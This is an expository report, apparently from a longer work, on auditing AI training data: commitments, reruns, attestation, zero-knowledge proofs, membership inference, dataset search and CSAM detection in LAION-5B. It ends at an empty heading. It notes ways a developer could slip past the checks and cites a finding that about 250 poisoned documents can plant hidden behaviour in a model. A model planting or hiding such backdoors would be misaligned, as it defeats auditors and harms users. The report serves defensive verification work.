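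Facebook accidentally gave researchers a dataset without the US users whose political leanings Facebook could not detect, about half of its US users. Nobody outside the company noticed for a year and a half. In August 2021 Facebook published a separate report on its most widely viewed posts, and Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that the researchers' data did not match it, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data*. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes Gary King, a co-chair of Social Science One, as saying that dozens of papers had relied on the dataset by then.

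In an addendum to their study of the dataset, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis on corrected data. Their estimate of the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests it was an accident, but the researchers could not have found it by studying the data more carefully. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) quotes Cody Buntain, one of the researchers who used the dataset, as saying they "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

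A secure research environment would not have helped, because its controls keep data from leaking, and an analysis still runs when half the dataset is missing. Auditors of training data have a harder task than Giglietto did. They rarely have public figures to compare with the data, and they need to know that the developer trained the model on the files they are shown and nothing else.

### Commitments

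A commitment is a short digital fingerprint of a dataset, deposited at a given time, which exposes any later change. The developer makes one in three steps:

1. A program computes a fingerprint of each file, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. The program joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair. It repeats this until only one fingerprint, called the root, is left.
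3. Before training starts, the developer deposits the root with a regulator, a neutral host or a public register that records the date.

The root reveals nothing useful about the data. To prove later that a file belongs to the dataset, the developer hands over the file and the neighbouring fingerprints needed to recompute the root. For a billion files, the proof needs only about 30 fingerprints, or about one kilobyte.

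If the auditor's program can read the whole collection, it can recompute the root and detect even one changed file. At the reading speed recommended earlier for inspections, this takes about a day. If that is too slow or expensive, the auditor can check a random selection of files instead. If the developer altered 1% of the files after depositing the root, each check has a 99% chance of picking an unaltered file. The chance that 300 checks all pick unaltered files is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered file.

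The number of checks an auditor needs depends on the share of files altered and hardly at all on the size of the collection. If the developer altered only 0.1% of the files, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of catching an altered file, and the auditor would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. A spot check would almost certainly miss a single replaced book.

The auditor should draw some files from the committed list, to catch deletions, and some from the folders on display, to catch additions. A file that the developer can't produce must count as altered. Longer files should have a higher chance of selection, or the developer could hide a lot of changed text in a few very long ones. The developer must finalize what it will show before the draw.

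A commitment made after training proves little about what the model was trained on, because the developer could delete pirated books before computing the root and every check would still succeed. A commitment made at the start of an audit is still useful because it prevents the developer from removing files in response to the auditor's searches.

Even if a developer commits to its data before training, it could deposit roots for two datasets, train on one and show the auditor the other. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes tying the commitment to a particular training run. The developer would publish a single fingerprint covering the dataset, the model's design and the starting values of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers who change their data partway through a run would have to commit to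 each new portion before using it. These commitments show only what the developer said it would train on.

### Logs, checkpoints and reruns

Training leaves records that can connect the dataset to the model. A log lists the settings and the order in which the model processed the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and developers of large models save many of them anyway. For a model with 405 billion weights, one copy is about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

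An auditor needs little compute to compare the log with the committed dataset, however large the model is. But the developer wrote the log and could have invented it. The developer could even claim that the finished model was the random starting point of a training run that never happened.

To test the records, the auditor can load a checkpoint, train it on the data that the log lists next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for verifying training runs in scientific research, shows how to do this without storing every checkpoint. The researcher who trains the model publishes a fingerprint of each batch of checkpoints. A random draw then picks which stretches of training to rerun, using a number that did not exist when the fingerprint was published, such as one from the next block of a blockchain. The researcher keeps the checkpoints for those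 stretches and deletes the rest.

The rerun won't match the original exactly, because processors add up long sums in slightly different orders each time. The auditor therefore compares the distance between the rerun's final weights and the saved checkpoint with the distance the weights moved during that stretch of training. *OVIG* (2026), a rival proposal, objects that many such checks reduce a whole stretch of training to one distance between endpoints. Developers can instead force training to repeat exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a model with 7 billion weights.

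Rerunning 1% of a training run takes about 1% of the original computing, or about $1 million for a run that cost $100 million. The auditor also needs hardware similar to the developer's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using a data center that both sides trust, where partial reruns could verify practically every property of the training, including the data. A neutral host could provide such a data center for an audit.

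### Proof of training data

With reruns this expensive, an auditor needs some way to choose which stretches to rerun. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed cheap tests that cover every stretch and point to the suspicious ones. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer combines the fingerprints of all the training items with a random number to make a "seed". The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
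2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints.
3. The auditor receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and checks that the developer used the right starting weights and order.
4. The auditor takes about 1% of the items from each stretch and measures how well successive checkpoints predict them. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just been trained on, so the improvement should peak at the checkpoint right after that stretch.
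5. The auditor plots how far the weights moved in each stretch, and reruns any stretch that looks odd.

The seed makes it hard to invent a false training history. Changing one character in the dataset would completely reshuffle the order of the training data, and the checkpoints would no longer show the right pattern of short-term memory.

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting reruns. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens, and also tested public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to 1 billion weights. The memory test could distinguish a stretch of training that the developer had reported honestly from one in which the developer had skipped 5% of the text.

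The memory test failed when researchers secretly added 50% more text to one stretch of training, because an auditor can only test text they know about. But the weights had moved unusually far, and a rerun confirmed that something was wrong. A developer who added a modest amount of text to a few stretches would get past both checks.

Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. Their GPT-2 training run had 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, so a 100,000-word novel, at roughly 130,000 tokens, would fill only about a quarter of one step. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which makes up a good deal of post-training, because the model learns from its own attempts at practice tasks and nobody can fix that data in advance.

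*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) generalises the approach and adds a test of whether the checkpoints improve at the rate expected from experience with other models. This might expose a crudely forged training history, but it wouldn't detect one extra novel in the training data, because that wouldn't change the rate.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the newest system of this kind, which checks training as it happens. A program on the developer's machines records fingerprints of the data and of the model's state before and after every update, and links the records in a signed chain. It also replays a random 1% of the updates. The auditor can then check the chain with little computation and ask whether a given text was used.

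Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the system, training the largest model on two processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times the memory. The system almost always caught additions, removals and substitutions large enough to poison a model, including additions that the 2023 memory test missed. Small changes can still get through because a single altered update has only a 1% chance of being replayed. The chance of detection reaches 95% at about 300 altered updates.

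A more serious weakness is that the recording program runs on the developer's own machines, protected mainly by scrambled code that is hard to reverse-engineer. Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't copy or forge the program. That may be reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models they have built, but a leading AI company has far more skill and far more to gain. Liu and Sharma's security proofs instead assume a cryptographic check of the program, which would be slower.

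### Hardware attestation

A secure enclave, the sealed part of a processor described earlier, could replace the scrambled code. It would load the committed dataset, confirm its fingerprint, run the training program, and sign a report listing the fingerprints of the data, the program and the finished model. The auditor would then compare the report with the deposited commitment.

This adds little computing time, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the enclave. The size of large training runs is another obstacle. The earlier enclave trials used small models that were already trained, whereas Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 graphics processors. Each processor would have to prove what it had done and pass its results securely to the others.

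A more modest idea is for each chip to occasionally save and sign a fingerprint of the part of the model it holds. An auditor could then compare these fingerprints with the developer's checkpoints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that this was one to five years away. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years.

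Auditors could attach their own recording devices to the cables between the developer's machines. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, these network taps capture evidence during the run, and checkers in offline rooms later examine random samples of it. The taps give the auditor a record that the developer didn't write, but they can't record data moving between chips inside one machine.

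Whatever the hardware, the auditor also has to confirm that the attested model is the one customers use. Beers and Toner mention protection against swapping in a different model only as a possible addition to future versions of OpenMined's system.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs that a developer can use to show that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything more about the model or the dataset. The developer doesn't have to show an auditor the data, and nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer.

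The developer first commits to the dataset and the weights. Software rewrites the training calculations as equations in whole-number arithmetic, and the developer commits to every intermediate value. The auditor then sends random challenges. If a calculation is false, the equations don't hold, and the developer has a negligible chance of answering the challenges consistently.

Auditors can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing one is very slow. The table includes systems covered by Xia and colleagues, among them *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), and two systems from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The times come from different hardware and settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

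| System | What the developer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an older image model | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step on committed data | Size not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

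Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Both fine-tuning systems in the table adjust only a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. Even so, VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a training step as the step itself takes, and proving 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours. That could be practical for a short round of post-training. For pretraining, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the work by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a 90-day run on the same machines would take more than 120,000 years.

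Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then picks the test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. This order stops the developer from adjusting the model to the test, but the proof doesn't directly show which data the model was trained on.

In a design published in June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a developer needs to prove only the training steps that an auditor picks at random. The developer commits to its calculations as it goes, and network taps record the traffic between machines. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months.

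Nobody has built this design, and the proposal lists 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and are now common among frontier models. It also relies on training being exactly repeatable, which slows training down.

Even a perfect proof that the committed dataset is the training data could miss the use of pirated books. A developer could have another model summarize or imitate the books, then train the new model on that text. The committed dataset would be complete and genuine but contain none of the original books, so the auditor would have to ask where the synthetic text came from.

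### Membership inference

The methods described so far require the developer to keep records or run special software. An auditor can also look for traces of the training data in the finished model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an advantage of this kind of evidence is that an auditor can attribute a model's answers to that model with certainty.

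Membership inference estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts a text and treats an unusually good prediction as a sign that the model was trained on it. Stronger versions train many comparison models, some with the item and some without, and check which group the real model resembles.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest membership inference attacks by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They scored the attack by how often it ranked a random training item above a random outside item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For models that saw each item once and had the usual amount of data for their size, scores ranged from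 0.55 to 0.70 and did not steadily rise or fall with model size.

Repetition made the traces clearer. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model on half the data twice instead of all of it once, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Developers do repeat some material, as Beam's did with code, so an auditor has a better chance of finding traces of that material. But each test used 128 comparison models, and no auditor could afford to train that many at the size of a frontier model.

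Methods that need less computation do worse. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Because the training order was random, they could compare text a model had already been trained on with text it would be trained on later in the same run. None of the methods beat guessing by a statistically significant margin.

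Many earlier studies had reported much better results. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training items and articles from after 2023 as outside items. Wang and colleagues point to a simple word-counting program that identified 94.7% of the training articles, with 5% false alarms, without using the model, because it had learned to tell old articles from new ones.

For an audit, the average score matters less than the number of false accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends measuring how many training items a method finds when it wrongly flags very few others. On the largest Pythia model, the best method found 1.6% of the training items while wrongly flagging 1% of the other items. At those rates, an auditor who tested 10,000 books, 1,000 of which were used in training, would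 correctly flag about 16 and wrongly flag about 90.

In a real dispute, the auditor wouldn't know the rate of false alarms. To measure it, they would need a version of the model trained without the disputed book, and nobody has trained one. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) calls evidence from membership inference unsound for this reason. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these methods often flag items that merely resemble a training item. A developer could discredit the auditor by showing a judge a list of these errors.

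An author can test whether a model was trained on their text by choosing one sentence at random from 1,000 similar ones and publishing only that one. If the model wasn't trained on it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will assign that sentence the highest probability of the set. Hidden watermarks work in a similar way. Authors have to plant the sentence or watermark before the developer collects the data, so neither method works for a book already in circulation. Getting the model to reproduce a long passage is also strong evidence.

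Even a very accurate test could not show that the developer trained only on the data shown, because the auditor has to supply each text to be tested. A negative result is also weak evidence that a text was not used, since the best low-compute method missed more than 98% of the training items in the Pythia test.

An auditor with access to the data can still use membership inference to decide what to investigate. If a set of pirated books is missing from the files shown, the auditor can compare the model's predictions on those books with its predictions on similar books that could not have been in its training data. A clear difference would justify asking for the download logs and rerunning part of the training.

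## Searching and sampling a very large dataset

Even when the files are genuine, an auditor can easily miss what is in them. With trillions of tokens to examine, an auditor would start with counts that take little compute and cover the whole dataset, then search for particular texts and images, and leave most of the reading until the end.

### Listing the sources

The auditor first needs to know how many documents came from each source. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, examined ten open datasets totaling more than 35 terabytes. If a dataset stores the web address of each page, a program can count the pages from each site. In C4, a cleaned-up web crawl, every site supplied less than 0.05% of the pages. In another dataset, about 6% of the image captions came from Shopify, which hosts online shops.

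The count for C4 took under six minutes and cost about 90 cents. All the analyses together cost $443 for C4's 839 gigabytes, excluding the search engine. At that price, analyzing 300 terabytes would cost about $160,000.

Measuring document lengths also reveals anomalies. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile, a popular open dataset, were exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had cut off documents in a set of mathematics exercises at that length. The longest document was an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens. It came from Books3, a collection of pirated books, so an auditor looking for piracy could have started there.

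Only five of the ten datasets recorded web addresses. An address shows where a crawler found a text but not who wrote it, so a novel pasted into a forum counts as a forum page. For everything else, the auditor depends on the developer's records, backed by independent checks.

### Searching for exact text

A simple search program reads the whole collection every time, which is why one search of OpenAI's data would have taken more than six hours. An index built in advance avoids this by listing every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so that all copies of a phrase are next to each other. A program using the index finds the first and last copies by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. Even with 10 trillion positions, it needs only about 43 halvings for each.

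*Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of this kind for 5 trillion tokens that answers queries in a fraction of a second. It takes up 7 bytes per token, so an index of 10 trillion tokens would fill 70 terabytes. In *Infini-gram mini* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text, but this made searches slower. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine. Their system counts the occurrences of a short phrase in under half a second, and those of a 1,000-character passage in 25 seconds or less.

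At that rate, 75 machines could index 300 terabytes in about five days. The developer should build the index before the auditors arrive. The auditors can then rebuild a randomly chosen part of it to check that it matches the files.

Exact search misses a passage if a single capital letter or quotation mark differs. An auditor can allow for such differences by cutting the text into short pieces and counting how many appear in the data. Xu and colleagues did this with questions from 24 tests of AI models. They used 50-character pieces and called a question contaminated if at least 80% of its pieces appeared. In one large training dataset, 28% of the questions they checked from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, were contaminated, as were 40% of the passages from a reading test.

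Short texts produce accidental matches. The question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched an unrelated piece of dialogue, and 1% to 3% of the questions flagged as contaminated were false matches of this sort. The compressed index also can't efficiently find documents that contain two separate phrases, such as a person's name and a diagnosis, though the original infini-gram can.

### Searching for near-duplicates

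Exact matching can miss overlap between datasets. Elazar and colleagues compared fingerprints of whole documents in two datasets of scientific papers, one of which is a cleaned version of the other. They found no overlap because the two datasets format the papers differently.

A common way to find near-duplicates, called MinHash, has three steps:

1. The program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, turns each run into a scrambled number, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share of their runs that they have in common.
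2. It repeats this with 100 different ways of scrambling, which gives 100 numbers per document, and arranges them in 20 groups of five.
3. Any two documents that agree on a whole group become candidates for a closer comparison.

Two documents that share 80% of their runs have a 33% chance (0.8^5) of matching on any one group and a more than 99.9% chance (1 − (1 − 0.33)^20) of matching on at least one of the 20. For two documents that share 30%, the chance of matching on at least one is about 5%. At eight bytes per number, the numbers for a billion documents take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk.

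MinHash compares whole documents, so it would miss a chapter inside a much longer file unless the auditor split the file up first. It also misses translations and summaries. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens and finds a passage even if someone has added or removed words, or replaced them with words of similar meaning. Looser matching returns more unrelated passages, which the auditor has to read and discard.

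### Matching against lists of known images

Auditors search for images of child abuse using a program that compares fingerprints of the dataset's images against a list from a child-protection body, because looking at such images is a crime in many countries. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps one such list. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding it. By the end of 2025 it was sharing more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies.

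An exact fingerprint, like those in a commitment, changes completely if someone resizes the image or saves it again. A perceptual fingerprint, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, describes what the image looks like and changes only slightly, so the program counts any fingerprint that is close enough as a match. Both kinds can find only images that someone has already put on a list.

An operator using perceptual fingerprints has to decide how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web for child sexual abuse material before training its models, and reported everything its software flagged. Amazon used "an over-inclusive threshold", according to a spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Staff later reviewed the 1,098,047 flagged images and videos and confirmed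 4,376, or about one in 250, as Amazon (2026) told a US senator. A loose threshold makes sense when people check the matches before anyone reports them, but Amazon reviewed them afterwards and had to retract the other 1,093,671 reports.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.8 billion links to images, with captions, published by the German nonprofit LAION. Stability AI used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included links to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

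David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, started with a sample of links that an outsider had found suspicious. PhotoDNA matched none of them. Checking the whole dataset wasn't practical, because the service accepted about five images a second by default, as he recalls in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. At that speed, 5.8 billion images would take about 37 years. He narrowed the search in several steps:

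1. He picked the images most likely to be abusive, using keywords and the "unsafe" scores that LAION's own classifier had given them, and sent these to PhotoDNA.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection looked at the matches and removed any false ones.
3. He searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. A classifier from the child-safety group Thorn scored images that matched no list, and the Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring ones.
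5. He compared exact fingerprints stored with the dataset against NCMEC's list.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers did not view any abuse images. They found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links that Stanford's David Thiel checked were already dead, so he could not tell what images had been there when developers trained on them. His "gut feeling" was that the real number was two to five times what he found.

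LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. In August 2024 it published a new version after comparing the old one with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with 3,114 from Thiel. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links that matched. Anyone comparing the two versions could have used the difference to find illegal images, so LAION hid the matching links among tens of millions of others it removed at the same time. The withdrawal did not affect models already trained on the data. Thiel thought there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone.

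LAION calls 2,236 "a strict upper bound" on links to abuse images known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead. The figure doesn't refute claims that there were many thousands, as LAION says it does, because the lists could have missed many links. The two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 matches between them, so at least 1,089 of the links matched only Thiel's much shorter list. Exact matching against 16.2 million fingerprints therefore missed about half of the links LAION removed, and nobody knows how many links all the lists missed together.

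Thiel and LAION agree that LAION's original filters were not enough and that anyone who builds such a dataset should check it against expert lists. Other developers now do this. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in AI training data, not counting reports from Amazon.

### Fingerprint indexes in lawsuits

Fingerprints can also spare a developer from opening its data to the other side in a lawsuit. The law firm Sterne Kessler suggests that a developer compute a fingerprint for every work in its dataset and let the plaintiffs compare their own works against the resulting index of fingerprints.

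The index should contain fingerprints of short passages, because one fingerprint per work would fail in the same way as the comparison of scientific papers. The developer could convert all the text to lower case, remove the punctuation, and compute a fingerprint for each block of 50 words. 10 trillion tokens would produce about 150 billion fingerprints, or 1.2 terabytes. The plaintiffs would then compute a fingerprint for every run of 50 words in their books, starting at each word in turn. They would find any copied stretch of 99 words or more, because it must contain at least one whole block.

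The developer could leave works out of the index, so an auditor would need to pick files at random and check that the index contains their fingerprints. A match also doesn't show the surrounding text, which can be decisive in court. According to Sterne Kessler, the judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* ruled for the publisher without a trial after access to the training data let the court see the copied material.

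Music companies sued Udio, which makes an AI music generator. Under a protocol filed in March 2025, Udio let them run Audible Magic, a ready-made program that identifies recordings, on the audio files in its training data. Such programs recognise a recording by its sound, so they can usually find a song in a different file format. They can find only recordings in their reference catalogue, and would probably miss a new performance of the same song.

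### Using classifiers

To find a particular kind of item, such as abusive posts or patients' letters, an auditor needs a program that checks each document. The simplest program searches for listed words or patterns. Another option is a classifier, which is trained on examples that people have labelled.

Elazar and colleagues looked for toxic language with both a word list and a classifier, and got very different results. In C4, the word list flagged 0.01% of documents and the classifier flagged 5.75%. C4's creators had already filtered it with a word list, so most of the toxic language that remained was the kind such lists miss. In one collection of scientific papers, the word list flagged 17% of documents, more than in any of the web crawls, because papers are long and a single listed word was enough to flag one.

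The classifier, a small, old-fashioned one, took just over three hours to run on C4 and cost $31. At that rate, 300 terabytes would cost about $11,000. A large language model would make better judgements but would need far more computing.

An auditor can't report the number of flagged documents as the number of abusive ones. Two error rates come into it. Sensitivity is the share of abusive documents that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless documents that it leaves alone. If p is the true share of abusive documents, the share it flags is

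flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a classifier for abusive content flags 0.5% of a billion documents, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.8%. The true share of abusive documents is then p = (0.005 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.003 / 0.898, or about 0.33%. About 2 million of the 5 million flagged documents are harmless, and the classifier missed about 330,000 abusive ones.

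The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 99.5% instead of 99.8%, false alarms alone would account for every flagged document, and the estimate would be zero. Testing the classifier on 1,000 harmless documents isn't enough to tell these cases apart. If it wrongly flags two of them, the true false-alarm rate could be between 0.02% and 0.72%, so p could be between zero and about 0.53%.

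Having people read a random sample of the flagged documents is easier. Elazar and colleagues did this with 100 examples of each kind of personal data they searched for. In a large web crawl, 66% of the apparent phone numbers were real, or an estimated 4 billion. In a set of image captions, only 7% were real.

That check doesn't show what the classifier missed. In the example above, it missed about one in 3,000 of the documents it didn't flag, so people would have to read tens of thousands of unflagged documents to estimate how many it missed.

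### Reading a random sample

Auditors reading a random sample can notice things nobody thought to search for, but they rarely find uncommon items. If a kind of item makes up a share p of the dataset, each random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the earlier example, one web page in 10,000 gives a named person's medical condition. A sample of 10,000 pages has a 63% chance of including at least one such page, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. At a minute per page, one person would need about three months to read 30,000 pages.

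An auditor who finds nothing can use the same formula to put an upper limit on how common the material is. At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with no hits in n random pages is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this is very close to 3/n. An auditor who reads 3,000 random pages and finds no medical details can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that such details appear on at most about one page in 1,000. In a collection of a billion pages, that could still be a million pages.

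Some items do harm at far lower rates. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in both small and much larger language models. With 250 such documents in a billion, p is 0.00000025, and an auditor needs about 12 million draws for a 95% chance of catching one. Reading that many would take one person about 100 years of full-time work. For the same chance of catching one of the 1,008 confirmed images in LAION-5B, an auditor would have needed a random sample of about 17 million.

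Thiel succeeded because he looked where abuse images were most likely to be. If a classifier could reduce the billion documents to 100,000 suspicious ones that included all 250 poisoned documents, about 1,200 random draws from those would probably include at least one poisoned document. But an attacker would try to make the poisoned documents look ordinary, so the classifier could miss them. If the auditor samples the suspicious documents and finds nothing, the 3/n rule limits the poisoning rate only among those documents, not in the rest of the dataset.

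The formula assumes that readers notice everything they are looking for. If they notice only 80% of medical details, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n). Documents also vary widely in length. Some in the Pile are empty and one is a whole encyclopedia, so an auditor who wants to know what share of the text is medical should draw passages instead of documents.

### Wording the results

Readers will misunderstand a number if the auditor doesn't say what it counts. When NCMEC announced 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025, newspapers and senators thought they were about images made by AI. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon's scans of its training data, and that none of those involved AI-generated images. The misunderstanding lasted six months, and it emerged even later that nearly all of Amazon's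 reports were false alarms.

| Result | What the auditor can write |
|---|---|
| An exact search finds no match | "No 50-word passage from the novel appears word for word in the files we searched." |
| No image matches a list | "No image matched NCMEC's list as of 1 March." |
| A classifier flags 0.5% of documents | "We estimate that 0.33% of the documents are abusive. Given the classifier's errors, the true figure could be between 0 and 0.53%." |
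| Readers find 12 cases in 10,000 random pages | "About 0.12% of pages give a named person's medical condition (95% confidence interval 0.06% to 0.21%)." |
| Readers find no cases in 3,000 random pages | "We found none. With 95% confidence, at most one page in 1,000 gives a named person's medical condition." |

An auditor's report of finding nothing means little unless the auditor also says which files they searched, what counted as a match, and how well the method detects examples known to be in the data. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it searches its training data for child abuse material, and it has not reported any from that data. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the data contains such material, because they don't know which lists of known material Anthropic used, how close a match had to be, or how much of the data it scanned.

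If a test search finds 45 of 50 known documents, the auditor should publish that figure beside the result. The auditor can write "there are none" only about things a program can check completely, such as exact matches to a fixed list in a fixed set of files. For anything that depends on a classifier or a sample, the auditor has to give the largest amount that the audit could have missed.

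## Checking what leaves the environment

Before auditors can publish their results, someone has to make sure that the results reveal nothing confidential. Secure research environments call this output checking. Staff check every table, chart or file against the rules of statistical disclosure control before it passes through the airlock.

The law rarely requires output checking. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) recommend it in *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide from the University of the West of England, mainly because researchers make mistakes when they protect the data themselves, and because the public and data owners now expect it. They admit there is little evidence so far that a leak through research results does great damage.

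### The usual rules

Checkers look first for small numbers. If a table shows that three people in a village have a rare disease, their neighbours may work out who they are. The Department for Education sets its minimum at ten people. *Output Review Process v2.0*, by Testa, Postlethwaite and colleagues, sets it at five for ICODA, an international alliance for health data research. It also restricts zeros, because a table showing that nobody in a class passed an exam reveals every pupil's result. The highest and lowest values can also be a problem, since each may belong to one person.

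Another rule, the dominance rule, blocks publication of a total when one contributor supplies most of it. Suppose a dataset contains a million pages in some language from 40 publishers, with 900,000 from the largest and 80,000 from the second largest. If the auditor publishes the total, the second publisher can subtract its own pages and conclude that the largest supplied at most 920,000, which is within about 2% of the true figure. Data owners often don't bother with this rule, according to Green and colleagues, but it is relevant to training data because developers license text from a few large publishers and may have promised to keep the amounts secret.

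Checkers can also ask for rounding, for example to the nearest five or ten. This hides small differences and hardly affects a count in the millions.

### Exceptions, second opinions and delays

Under fixed rules, a checker refuses any table that breaks a rule. Under what Green and colleagues call a principles-based system, researchers can ask for an exception if the result is important and doesn't identify anyone. Most British environments use this system. The guide favors it because services with fixed rules all make informal exceptions without explaining why.

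Audits would often need such exceptions. If a dataset contains three copies of a pirated novel, a strict minimum of ten would block that finding, even though reporting it would endanger no one's privacy.

Two people normally check each output. The second can wait until the first has approved it, which saves time, but the second checker may then trust the first too much. At OpenSAFELY, the system for English GP records, the two work independently. According to the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service*, all the checkers are researchers who use the platform, and they have to pass a test that includes sample requests. Checkers approve each file, approve it subject to changes, or reject it. Researchers have to describe what each file shows and how they protected it. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* also limits file size and the number of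 rows in a table. After release, only people with the right role on the project can see the files until the researchers publish.

OpenSAFELY aims to answer requests within seven days, and ICODA allows two weeks. Green and colleagues suggest setting the deadline from experience. If a service clears 85% of requests within a day and another 10% within three days, it should promise a reply within three days and use that reply to tell the people behind the remaining 5% that they will have to wait longer. They warn against a generous deadline because the work tends to take all the time allowed.

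Most of the cost of checking outputs comes from paying trained staff. A service can save money by giving routine tables to junior checkers or software and keeping its experienced staff for unusual requests. An audit of training data would produce many unusual requests, so checking its outputs would probably cost more than checking those of a typical statistical project.

### Subtracting one table from another

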